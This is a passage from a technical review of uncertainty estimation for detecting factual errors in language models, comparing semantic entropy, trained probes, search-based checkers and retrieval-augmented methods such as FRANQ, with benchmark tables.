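If the similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 for all others, U is the number of distinct meanings. Five answers about Teixeira score 3 if three of them share one meaning and the other two each have a different one. Five answers of "2023" score 1, the lowest possible score, and so would five answers of "2020".

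The case is weaker for P(True). Chen and colleagues plot the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and find that answers with a high P(True) form a dense group separate from answers with a low P(True). But the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so we should expect some separation whether or not the score reflects which answers are true.

Their main objection is that all these methods miss confident errors, which are false answers that a model gives consistently and with high probability. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studies such errors on questions whose answers the model knows. In one setting, only about 20% of the hallucinations of Mistral, another open model, exceeded a certainty threshold of 0.5, so certainty still carried information about error.

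*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a worse case. It groups models' answers to multiple-choice questions by the popularity of the chosen option. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular picks to 0.03 for the most popular. When the correct option was "None of the Above", models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. Because the most popular picks were nearly always wrong, these questions are a harsher test than an ordinary mix, but they show that confidence can be almost useless on a whole class of errors.

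A detector can have good average results and still be unable to find errors the model makes consistently. Suppose 100 right answers all have a semantic entropy of zero, 80 of 100 wrong answers score higher, and the other 20 also score zero. The AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, although the detector cannot find a fifth of the errors. Chen and colleagues make the same point in reply to the objection that consistency is a good enough proxy for correctness. They argue that easy cases dominate the average.

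They also report that UE methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. For Qwen2.5-32B on the question-answering dataset QASC, they listed the most uncertain 10%, 20% and 30% of questions according to each method. They then computed the Jaccard similarity of the lists, which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The bottom row gives the calculated overlap expected from two unrelated scores.

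| Pair of methods | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and EigValLaplacian | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| EigValLaplacian and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two unrelated scores | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

If each list held 100 questions, a similarity of 0.134 would mean that about 24 were on both. That is more than chance would produce, but low for methods that supposedly measure one quantity, the model's uncertainty. The low overlap is also a problem for Chen and colleagues, because semantic entropy and EigValLaplacian both measure how many meanings a set of samples contains, and a shared mechanism should produce more similar lists. The figures cover only one model and one dataset, and they do not show which list contains more wrong answers.

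The scores also depend on things unrelated to the facts. Chen and colleagues cite the wording of prompts and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Bakman and colleagues found that a prompt telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation made many UE methods worse at finding errors, especially those based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities.

However, the critique does not apply to every model-only detector. Chen and colleagues exempt token-level entropy, though they consider it weak, and ensembles of separately trained models. They also exempt, and recommend, classifiers trained on correctness labels, such as SAPLMA. SAPLMA retrieves nothing, so the exclusion rule allows it. Liang and colleagues give an illustrative mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agree on a wrong result, yet its hidden state lies near a direction associated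 with uncertainty. An error that looks confident from the answers alone may therefore still show up in the network's hidden state. One can accept the whole case against consistency and still keep web search out of UE. Chen and colleagues themselves propose search engines mainly as a way to produce labels.

### Is a score that predicts errors a measure of truth?

Chen and colleagues anticipate the objection that uncertainty concerns belief rather than truth. On this view, if bad training data have led a model to a coherent but false belief, a good measure of its uncertainty should report high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. They accept the distinction in theory and agree that measuring belief has value in research. But in practice, they write, a metric that accurately reports confidence in a hallucination is "an accomplice to the error rather than a safeguard". This argument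 is about usefulness, so a defender of the exclusion rule can accept it without changing the meaning of "uncertainty".

Their second reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that the field already treats UE as a measure of truth. Researchers compute AUROC against correctness labels, so a method does well only if its uncertainty scores tend to be higher for wrong answers. Bakman and colleagues' own definition also requires scores that rank wrong answers above right ones.

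The description of the field is accurate. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test their scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking measures such as AUROC. But Liang and colleagues separate the signal from the target used to test it. They define uncertainty as the dispersion of a model's predictive state, which they say has no ground truth, so researchers have to test the score against something else. Possible targets include correctness, grounding (whether the supplied text supports the answer), underspecification (whether the question has a single valid answer), and faithfulness (whether two signals from the same model agree, such as its stated confidence and the consistency of its answers).

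Testing a score against a target does not make it a measure of that target. A researcher could test the same semantic entropy against correctness and then against underspecification without changing the calculation or what it measures. A barometer likewise measures air pressure even if its owner only cares how well it predicts rain. Evaluating UE against correctness shows that researchers want help finding errors, not that UE measures correctness.

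If uncertainty has no ground truth, as this defence assumes, a higher AUROC shows that a method predicts errors better, not that it measures the model's uncertainty better. Chen and colleagues make the same complaint from the other side when they say that nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be, and Liang and colleagues call for new targets for work on the model's intrinsic uncertainty. A paper that ranks detectors by how well they find wrong answers therefore cannot justify leaving out a search-based checker by appealing to the meaning of "uncertainty". It needs a practical reason, such as cost or the need for a score before searching.

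There is also a formal definition that does put the truth inside uncertainty. Besides the entropy of the predictive distribution, Kang and colleagues present pointwise risk, the expected error of a prediction under the true distribution of answers:

$$R(\hat p\mid x)=\sum_{k}L\big(\hat p(y\mid x),k\big)\,p(y=k\mid x)$$

Here p̂ is the model's distribution, p is the true one, and L is a loss, for example 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The aleatoric part is the risk that would remain if the predictor used p, and the epistemic part is the rest. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to Teixeira having become a citizen in 2023, when the true year is 2020. The entropy of its prediction is 0. The pointwise risk is 1, the maximum, and all of it is epistemic, because a predictor that used p would make no error.

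Under that definition, a confident error is a case of extreme uncertainty, and a web page giving the right year is direct evidence of that uncertainty. Nobody can compute the risk exactly because p is unknown, so semantic entropy and a web search are both ways of estimating it. The Bayesian account gives no reason to call only one of them uncertainty estimation.

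## Do second models and labelled training data count as external?

The rule in the appendix requires an uncertainty method to rely on the model itself. The same appendix describes how Bakman and colleagues ran their 19 methods, several of which need more than the answering model. Semantic entropy uses a second language model to compare answers. SAPLMA and LARS are trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong. These additions conflict with the rule only if they can give a detector of hallucinations (again meaning factual errors) information about the world that the answering model lacks.

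### A second model that compares answers

Semantic entropy requires a way to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced the method, uses DeBERTa-large, a small language model fine-tuned on pairs of sentences to recognise when one implies the other. The model reads two answers, each preceded by the question, and outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Bakman and colleagues use a DeBERTa model in the same way, and their version of SentSAR, a method related to semantic entropy, uses another model to score how similar two answers are.

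The abstract of *Semantic Uncertainty* nonetheless states that the method "uses only a single model". Kuhn and colleagues apparently mean that one model generates all the answers, whereas earlier work sampled from an ensemble.

The second model does influence the score. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that its judgements were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, another question-answering dataset. Suppose it fails to match "He became a citizen in 2023" with "2023" and "In 2023". The five answers about Glover Teixeira then form clusters of two, one, one and one, and the entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.33, even though the answering model gave the same answers.

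DeBERTa may also contribute knowledge. To put "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" in one cluster, it needs the information that both names belong to the same man, which the answering model might lack. But this information only helps it decide whether two answers agree, and the method doesn't check whether either is right. If three of the five answers had been "2020" and only one "2023", the clusters would be the same sizes and the discrete version of the entropy would still be 0.95. If all five are "2023", the entropy is 0 regardless of what information DeBERTa has about Teixeira. A defender of the rule can therefore accept the second model without accepting any evidence against the claim.

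### What the labels teach

Labels can do as little as set a scale. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every step of an answer. They then compare it with a pool of such entropies from answers that a human or an LLM has accepted as sound. If F(z) is the share of the pool at or below z, the score is

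$$CES=\sqrt{F(\bar h)\,F(h_{\max})}$$

where h̄ is the new answer's average entropy and h_max its highest. If the average is at the 70th percentile of the pool and the maximum at the 95th, the score is √(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.82.

The labels only decide which answers enter the pool. Villani and colleagues show that if hallucinations are rare, pooling every answer gives nearly the same curve. When hallucinated answers supply 5% of the pooled entropies, F shifts by at most 0.05 at any point, apart from sampling error. They also report that the version without labels performs comparably, so the detector depends little on any facts about the world that the labels contain.

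SAPLMA depends on its labels, because they show the classifier which hidden states tend to accompany false statements. In the original test, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it, the classifier learned from statements on five topics and then rated statements on a sixth. It had no labels for the sixth topic, so any knowledge of that topic had to come from the language model's hidden states. *Truth is Universal* (2024) gives similar evidence for simpler, linear classifiers. One that learned from affirmative and negated statements about a single topic also worked on other topics. Another that had seen only affirmative statements failed on negated ones, so it had evidently learned a pattern that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in general.

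Bakman and colleagues' version of SAPLMA separates training and test data less strictly. They trained it on 13,000 samples from TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on questions from the same two datasets. LARS was trained on 18,000 samples, with 8,000 from TriviaQA and 5,000 each from GSM8K and NaturalQA.

Unlike SAPLMA, LARS takes the question and the answer as words, with a code after each answer token for the range its probability falls in. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Not Design, Learn*, built it from RoBERTa, a small language model already trained on a large body of text. They trained LARS partly because Llama-2-7B gave higher probabilities to dates than to people's names, although it was about equally accurate on both. From labelled examples, LARS can learn to discount high probabilities on dates. The bias towards dates is a property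 of the answering model, and any method for estimating that model's uncertainty would benefit from correcting for it.

But LARS could also use the words in other ways. It might learn that answers to some kinds of question are usually wrong, or the right date for Teixeira might have appeared in RoBERTa's training text. In the second case, LARS could raise the uncertainty of "2023" using a fact that the answering model lacks. The design doesn't prevent this, but it seems unlikely to explain much of LARS's performance, because RoBERTa is much smaller than the models it scores and probably stores far fewer facts.

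The labels themselves can hold little factual information. Each one answers a yes-or-no question about text that the model wrote, so 18,000 labels add at most 18,000 bits, or 2,250 bytes. That is about a page of plain text, too little to contain the answers to thousands of new questions. A detector trained on the labels can still learn patterns that suit one kind of question, and the results of Kang and colleagues suggest that this happens. The figures below are AUROCs for Llama-3 8B.

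| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |

The two trained methods outperform the third on the datasets in Bakman and colleagues' training mix, but not on biographies, which the mix doesn't include. The training mix may not be the only reason, because biographies are also long texts that have to be split into claims, and all three methods do worse on them.

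A detector can be trained without knowing which answers are right. Kang and colleagues also describe semantic entropy probes, classifiers that learn to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. The probes' training targets come from the answering model's own samples, grouped by a second model as before.

### A second model that knows more

For the person using the detector, a stronger model that judges the answer works much like the saved copy of Wikipedia, though it is less reliable and cannot show where it got its information. Suppose a small model answers "2023" every time, which is wrong, and a larger model has learned the right date. The larger model can mark the answer wrong without looking anything up.

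A judge plainly violates the requirement to rely on the model itself, although the appendix does not mention second models. Yaldiz and colleagues are more explicit in the LARS paper, where they list "a teacher model" beside internet search as an external resource that UE does without. But LARS uses RoBERTa, which is also a separate model with its own training, so they must object to what a teacher knows rather than to using a second network. This distinction is sensible but has no clear boundary, because replacing RoBERTa with steadily larger models would at some point turn LARS into a judge.

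The term "LLM-as-a-judge" has a second use. Bakman and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini the reference answer and have it decide whether other answers are correct, so it produces labels and does not act as a detector. A judge used as a detector gets no reference answer and has to rely on what it learned in training.

Using more models does not guarantee better detection. Kang and colleagues tested a method in which several LLMs collaborate. On GPT-4o-mini's answers to GSM8K, it reached an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.840 for LARS and 0.735 for semantic entropy. On Llama-3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, it reached only 0.632, compared with 0.799 for semantic entropy.

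Another approach is to put the same question to several models and measure how far they agree. If the models have the same design and training data but started from different random values, their disagreement approximates the epistemic part of the Bayesian formula. Excluding this approach from uncertainty estimation would be odd, since it is closer to the theory than any method that samples from a single model. But Kang and colleagues note that training even one LLM is so expensive that researchers usually have to work with a single one.

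In practice, the available models come from different companies and are trained on different data. Suppose the answering model gives "2023" in all five samples, while three other models each give "2020". The answering model's semantic entropy is 0. Taking one answer from each of the four models gives clusters of one and three, with an entropy of 0.56, so the error no longer looks certain. The other models have supplied a fact that the answering model lacked, and the 0.56 describes the four models as a group rather than any one of them. If all four had been trained on the same mistaken page and repeated its date, the entropy would be 0 again.

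### Probes trained on web-search labels

The hardest case combines a hidden-state classifier with a fact checker. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted to flag false names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They had several open models write long, detailed answers to questions on topics such as people, court cases and science. Claude 4 Sonnet, an LLM with web search, then marked the entities in each answer and looked for evidence on them. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or found too little information to decide.

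These labels trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state h of each token near the end of the network and outputs a probability:

$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

A linear probe learns only the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may have a high p. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the earlier layers of the network. Neither version searches for anything after training.

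Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with several scores based on the model's own uncertainty, including a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. The table gives AUROCs for two sizes of Llama. LongFact contains prompts like those used in training, HealthBench contains medical prompts that the probes had not seen, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
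|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The advantage is large on long answers. On LongFact with the 70B model, at a 10% false positive rate, the LoRA probe detects 72% of hallucinated entities and semantic entropy detects 39%. With the 8B model, the linear probe has little or no lead on short questions and mathematics, and on TriviaQA token entropy scores higher, at 0.938.

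Claude's labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. The same procedure labelled the long test answers, so reproducing Claude's mistakes may also raise the probes' scores somewhat.

The probe learned from the web search results which hidden states accompany errors, including errors the model makes with full confidence. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, so it can hardly store a list of false dates. The results on mathematics, where there are no names or dates to look up, also suggest that the probe learned a general pattern. A LoRA probe has more parameters, so it could store more individual facts, but it scores as well on the unseen medical prompts as on LongFact.

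A further experiment complicates the idea that a probe measures one model's uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues ran the answers of each of five models through the other four and applied those models' LoRA probes. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was applied to its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better, and all probes detected smaller models' errors more easily. Obeso and colleagues suggest that large models write true things that a smaller model cannot recognise as true. Larger models also get larger LoRA additions, which may explain part of their probes' advantage. Still, applying a large model's probe to a small model's answer resembles using a stronger model as a judge, even though nobody asks the large model a question.

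### Three tests

Chen and colleagues call supervised classifiers such as SAPLMA "externally grounded", while Bakman and colleagues count them as UE. These descriptions are compatible because the first refers to where the training labels came from and the second to what the detector uses to score an answer. Obeso and colleagues take a third position, contrasting their probes with both "uncertainty-based" methods and methods that verify claims externally.

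The exclusion rule is consistent only if it concerns what a method uses at the moment of scoring. A stricter reading would say that the web-search probe "relies on" the Internet because it could not have been made without it. But SAPLMA and LARS could not have been made without answer keys, which also come from outside the model, so the stricter reading would remove all three from UE, including two methods that Bakman and colleagues accept.

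Three tests keep these matters apart, and anyone can apply them to a new method:

1. Whose uncertainty does the score describe?
2. When the detector scores an answer, what facts bearing on its truth can enter from outside the answering model?
3. What facts about right and wrong answers entered when someone trained the detector? The original training of the language models does not count, since every LLM learns from outside text.

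| Method | Whose uncertainty | Outside facts at scoring | Outside facts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | answering model | none | none |
| Semantic entropy | answering model | none, only which answers match | none |
| Calibrated entropy (Villani and colleagues) | answering model | none | few, and optional |
| SAPLMA | answering model | none | about 13,000 labels |
| LARS | mainly the answering model | whatever RoBERTa knows | about 18,000 labels |
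| Web-search probe, own model's text | answering model | none | web-search labels |
| Web-search probe, another model's text | reading model | what the reading model knows | web-search labels |
| Stronger judge | judge | what the judge knows | none needed |
| Agreement across different models | the group | what the other models know | none needed |
| FacTool's search check | none, it compares the claim with evidence | web extracts | none needed |

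The second and third tests conflict most sharply. SAPLMA needs outside facts only in training, while FacTool works with ready-made LLMs and needs outside facts for every claim. Calling both "external" groups two detectors that fail in different ways. If a news site corrects a date tonight, FacTool can use the correction tomorrow, but the web-search probe will not change until someone retrains it. However, the probe still works when the web is unreachable.

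The first test is harder to apply to probes than the table suggests. If a model writes "2023" every time and a probe gives the date a 0.9 probability of being false, that probability comes from the model's hidden state, but the model's behaviour shows no doubt. Bakman and colleagues would call the 0.9 uncertainty because it uses the model's internals. Someone who thinks of uncertainty as what the model would bet on might call it error prediction instead. Both would agree that the probe used no outside fact about Teixeira when it produced the number.

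The second test is therefore the most useful for deciding what the exclusion rule covers, and it allows for degrees. For example, one could test how far LARS depends on its own reading of the text by training and testing a copy with every token probability set to the same value. Any AUROC above 0.5 would come from the words alone. The first two tests usually agree, since facts from another source tend to make the score describe that source. They disagree when documents are in the answering model's own input, because the score then still describes the answering model.

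## What is external when the answering model itself searches?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents and puts them in the model's input before the model writes its answer. An assistant with web search does much the same, except that the model usually writes the search queries. Either way, the probability of each token depends on the retrieved passages d as well as on the question x and the tokens already written:

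$$P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x,d)$$

Suppose d is a page that dates Glover Teixeira's citizenship to November 2020. Five sampled answers will probably all give 2020, which would make their semantic entropy 0. Computing semantic entropy requires no retrieval, but the score is low mainly because of a page that someone else wrote. It is not obvious whether this would still count as uncertainty estimation (UE) under Bakman and colleagues' rule. In this section, "hallucination" means a factual error, and "unfaithful" describes a claim that the retrieved text does not support.

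### Evidence fetched before the answer and after it

The rule probably excludes only scores that use documents the detector fetches for itself. Read literally, it would exclude every score computed with documents in the input, which would leave almost no way to estimate the uncertainty of an assistant that searches. Bakman and colleagues' formula fits the narrower reading because its inputs are x and the answer, and x can include retrieved passages. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) explicitly let the model's input be either a question alone or a question with documents.

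On this reading, however, the rule can classify nearly identical calculations differently. The automatic version of FActScore differs from P(True) mainly in adding retrieved passages to the prompt. In a RAG system, P(True) can also use retrieved passages, because they are already in the input. With the same passages and model, the two scores should be about equal. But FActScore counts as fact checking and P(True) as UE, only because the RAG system retrieved its passages before answering.

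The timing of the search still matters for catching errors. Suppose the RAG system retrieves a page that wrongly gives 2023. The model copies the date, and because the page is still in the input, its samples agree and P(True) is high. A checker that searches afterwards may find another page with the right date, or it may find the same wrong page again. Its advantage depends on finding evidence that the model lacked when it wrote the answer.

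### FRANQ: faithfulness first, then uncertainty

A detector for RAG can also use the retrieved passages without fetching more. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this with a method called FRANQ. For a claim c, they start from

$$P(c\text{ true})=P_f\,P(c\text{ true}\mid\text{faithful})+(1-P_f)\,P(c\text{ true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

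where P_f is the probability that the passages support the claim. This equation holds for any claim, but its three ingredients have to be estimated.

AlignScore, a small model built on RoBERTa, reads the claim and the passages and estimates P_f. In long answers, the estimate for faithful claims starts from the probability of the claim's tokens with the passages in the input. For unfaithful claims, FRANQ removes the passages and recomputes the probability of the same tokens:

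$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{t\in S(c)}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

S(c) is the set of tokens in the answer that express the claim. Fadeeva and colleagues call this score Parametric Knowledge because without the passages the model must rely on its parameters. For short answers, they use semantic entropy for the faithful case and the eigenvalue score EigValLaplacian for the unfaithful one.

FRANQ uses labelled claims to fit a step function that never decreases and converts each of these scores into the probability that the claim is true. The main version fits one function on faithful claims and another on unfaithful ones.

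Two invented claims show what the combination can and can't do. In the first, the retrieved page describes one of Teixeira's fights without mentioning his citizenship, but the model correctly adds "2020" from memory. In the second, the page wrongly gives 2023 and the model copies it.

| Claim | P_f | Estimate if faithful | Estimate if unfaithful | FRANQ | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2020", absent from the page | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.81 | true |
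| "2023", copied from the page | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86 | false |

A detector that scored only faithfulness would reject the true claim and accept the false one. FRANQ accepts both, because it treats a confident reading of the page as evidence that a faithful claim is true. If FRANQ scored faithful claims with the model's estimate without the page, the false claim's score would fall to 0.10. Fadeeva and colleagues found that this estimate, called Parametric Knowledge, worked best for faithful claims when they had GPT-4o plant plausible errors in half the passages. But it would also penalise a correct date that the model learned only from the page. The choice between the two settings therefore depends on how far one trusts the documents.

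For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues built a dataset from 76 questions: 44 difficult ones from RAGTruth, an existing RAG dataset, and 32 technical ones written by GPT-4. Four small open models each received three Wikipedia passages per question. GPT-4o split their answers into claims, a version of GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims, and annotators rechecked every claim labelled false or unverifiable. This recheck raised the accuracy of the labels on Llama 3B's answers from 78% to 91%.

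Of Llama 3B's claims, 91.0% were true and 62.6% were unfaithful, so at least 53.6% were both. Treating every unfaithful claim as a hallucination would have flagged about ten times as many claims as the 5.8% that were false. The unfaithful share was this high partly because the prompt asked the model to draw equally on the passages and its own knowledge.

FRANQ's two components also do well on different targets. AlignScore identified faithful claims with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.273 for Parametric Knowledge. Parametric Knowledge was better at separating true from false among unfaithful claims, scoring 0.667, while AlignScore scored 0.477, slightly below chance.

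The next table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for factual errors in long answers, counting only the first half of rejections. CCP checks for likely alternative tokens that would change a claim's meaning. XGBoost combines many decision trees, trained here on the labels with all the unsupervised scores as input.

| Method | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
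| Claim probability | −0.029 | 0.258 | 0.118 | 0.000 |
| P(True) | 0.207 | 0.170 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.115 | 0.219 | 0.138 | −0.003 |
| CCP | 0.169 | 0.181 | 0.108 | 0.216 |
| AlignScore | 0.108 | 0.233 | 0.119 | 0.058 |
| Parametric Knowledge | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.047 | 0.183 |
| XGBoost | 0.206 | 0.198 | −0.015 | 0.085 |
| FRANQ, no calibration | 0.181 | 0.362 | 0.162 | 0.200 |
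| FRANQ, shared calibration | 0.256 | 0.090 | −0.047 | 0.401 |
| FRANQ, separate calibration | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.184 | 0.208 |

FRANQ's main version, in the last row, beats every baseline except CCP on Gemma. The large differences between the three versions are a reason for caution, as is the small number of false claims, which made up about 6% of Gemma's 500 test claims, or roughly 30. Fadeeva and colleagues say that a version of FRANQ came first in every setting, but on Llama 8B plain token entropy scores higher on their other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.102 against 0.081 for FRANQ's best version.

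FRANQ's short-answer results are averages over TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, with 1,000 test questions from each. The main version beat the best baseline by 0.016 PRR on Llama 3B, 0.013 on Falcon 3B and 0.008 on Llama 8B, but lost to XGBoost by 0.018 on Gemma 12B. Calibration accounts for much of this performance. Without it, FRANQ scored 0.403 on Llama 3B, well below semantic entropy's 0.525.

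Fadeeva and colleagues call FRANQ an uncertainty estimation method and contrast it with search-based checkers because it needs no outside verification after the model answers. But FRANQ uses AlignScore to compare each claim with the retrieved passages, as a fact checker does. It counts as uncertainty estimation only if those passages are part of the system whose uncertainty it estimates.

### What retrieved documents do to uncertainty scores

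If documents are part of the system, an uncertainty score should respond sensibly to them. Soudani and colleagues set out five requirements for this, assuming that the documents are correct and don't contradict one another. Each requirement states how the score with a document should compare with the score without it.

| The document | The model | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| supports the answer | keeps its answer | fall |
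| contradicts the answer | keeps its answer | rise |
| supports only the new answer | changes from wrong to right | fall |
| supports only the old answer | changes from right to wrong | rise |
| is irrelevant | keeps its answer | stay about the same |

They tested seven UE methods on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, two older open models, with 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. None met all five requirements. One of the methods, the degree matrix, equals one minus the average similarity of all pairs among ten sampled answers, so it is 0 when all ten agree. Its averages on PopQA were:

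| Model | No document | Irrelevant document | Document from keyword search | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

For Mistral, an irrelevant document lowered the score almost as much as a relevant one. The Llama2 results suggest that such a drop comes from questions on which the document changed the answer. When an irrelevant document left Llama2's answer unchanged, the average score did not fall significantly (it went from 0.256 to 0.309), so the overall fall must come from the other questions. Some of the changed answers may be statements that the document lacks the information. A model can repeat these consistently without hallucinating, but they would count as wrong under a test that requires an exact match with the reference answer.

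The clearest failures were on the second and fourth requirements. When Llama2 kept a wrong answer after a keyword search, the degree matrix score fell from 0.286 to 0.101, although it should have risen. When the model changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the score fell from 0.320 to 0.128. In this test, Soudani and colleagues inferred from the reference answer that the document contradicted the model, which may not be true of every document a search returns. A second test, in which a classifier compared the answer with the document, gave similar results.

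They also propose a repair, which multiplies the uncertainty U by a factor that depends on the document. Let a₁ be the answer without the document and a₂ the answer with it. E measures whether the two answers agree, and R measures how far the document supports an answer. With the document checker MiniCheck supplying R, the adjusted score is

$$U_{adj}=\big(1.20-0.05\,E(a_1,a_2)-0.05\,R(a_1)-0.90\,R(a_2)\big)\,U$$

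The factor is 0.20 if the document fully supports an unchanged answer and 1.15 if it gives no support. With documents from a common retriever, this adjustment raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama2 from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. Most of the adjustment comes from the checker's reading of the document, so the improved score mixes UE with fact checking. It also depends on the documents being correct, since a page that wrongly gave 2023 would cut the uncertainty of "2023" to a fifth.

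The assumption that documents agree with each other matters too. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) distinguish intrinsic errors, which contradict or go beyond the supplied text, from extrinsic errors, where the model fails to recall what it should have learned in training. A true answer that contradicts the supplied text therefore counts as an intrinsic error. They prefer these terms to "factuality" and "faithfulness", which they argue treat every true answer as faithful. Fadeeva and colleagues don't use the words that way, and their dataset contains many claims that are true but unfaithful.

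One of Hajji and colleagues' tests uses passages that contradict themselves, so that no question about them has a valid answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469, and a score based on average token probability had 0.504. The contradictory passages seem to produce consistent answers, which gives a sampling method little to detect. A detector based on attention, the weights that control how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, reached 0.722. It combines a token's probability p_t with the confidence carried over from the previous token:

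$$c_t=\alpha p_t+(1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Here a_t is the average attention to the input in a chosen part of the network, so confidence falls when attention to the supplied text is low. Hajji and colleagues chose α to maximise AUROC on a group of benchmarks that includes this one, which probably inflates the result. Semantic entropy did best on questions about world knowledge without supplied documents. The attention detector retrieves nothing and uses no separate checker, but it helps find errors as judged against an outside text.

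### Search agents

A search agent can run several searches and choose each query after reading the previous results. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* both report that most UE research still concerns a single question followed by a single answer. *BAPO* (2026) describes the effectiveness of UE in search agents as unexplored, then tests token probability, how confident or doubtful the model's wording is, and the model's judgement of its own answer.

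An agent's tools can raise or lower its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one with a prompt that let it use a tool, and one with extra training in using it. The table gives each version's average confidence in its answers to the questions that all three got wrong.

| Dataset | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
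|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised the model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% without it to 43.1% in the trained version, but made the model more confident in its remaining errors. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the retrieved text and suggest that running code corrects false certainty because its output is exact. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the search questions and the mathematics problems differ in more than the tool. It also covers only one small model, and average confidence on wrong answers doesn't show how well confidence separates wrong answers from right ones.

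They then trained search agents with rewards for both correct answers and accurate stated confidence. Compared with existing methods, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by up to 68% and improved AUROC by up to 17%. Such training teaches the model how often it is right when it can search, which may be a poor guide to how often it is right from memory.

### Which system does the score describe?

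Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, give a formula that separates the uncertainty of a model from that of its retriever. They treat the retriever as choosing a document z at random, with more relevant documents more likely. If y is the final answer, its entropy is

$$H(y\mid x)=H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid x)-H(z\mid y,x)$$

The first term is the average uncertainty about the answer once the document is known. The second is the uncertainty about which document the retriever will choose. The third removes the part of that uncertainty that makes no difference to the answer.

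Suppose the retriever is equally likely to return a page that gives 2020 and one that gives 2023, and the model always copies the page. The first and third terms are 0 and the second is ln 2, so the whole system has an entropy of 0.69. If the page with 2023 is already in the input, resampling the answer gives an entropy of 0. If the model without any page outputs "2020" 60% of the time and "2023" otherwise, its entropy is 0.67. All three figures are correct. The first describes the system before it searches, the second describes the model with one particular page, and the third describes the model without any page.

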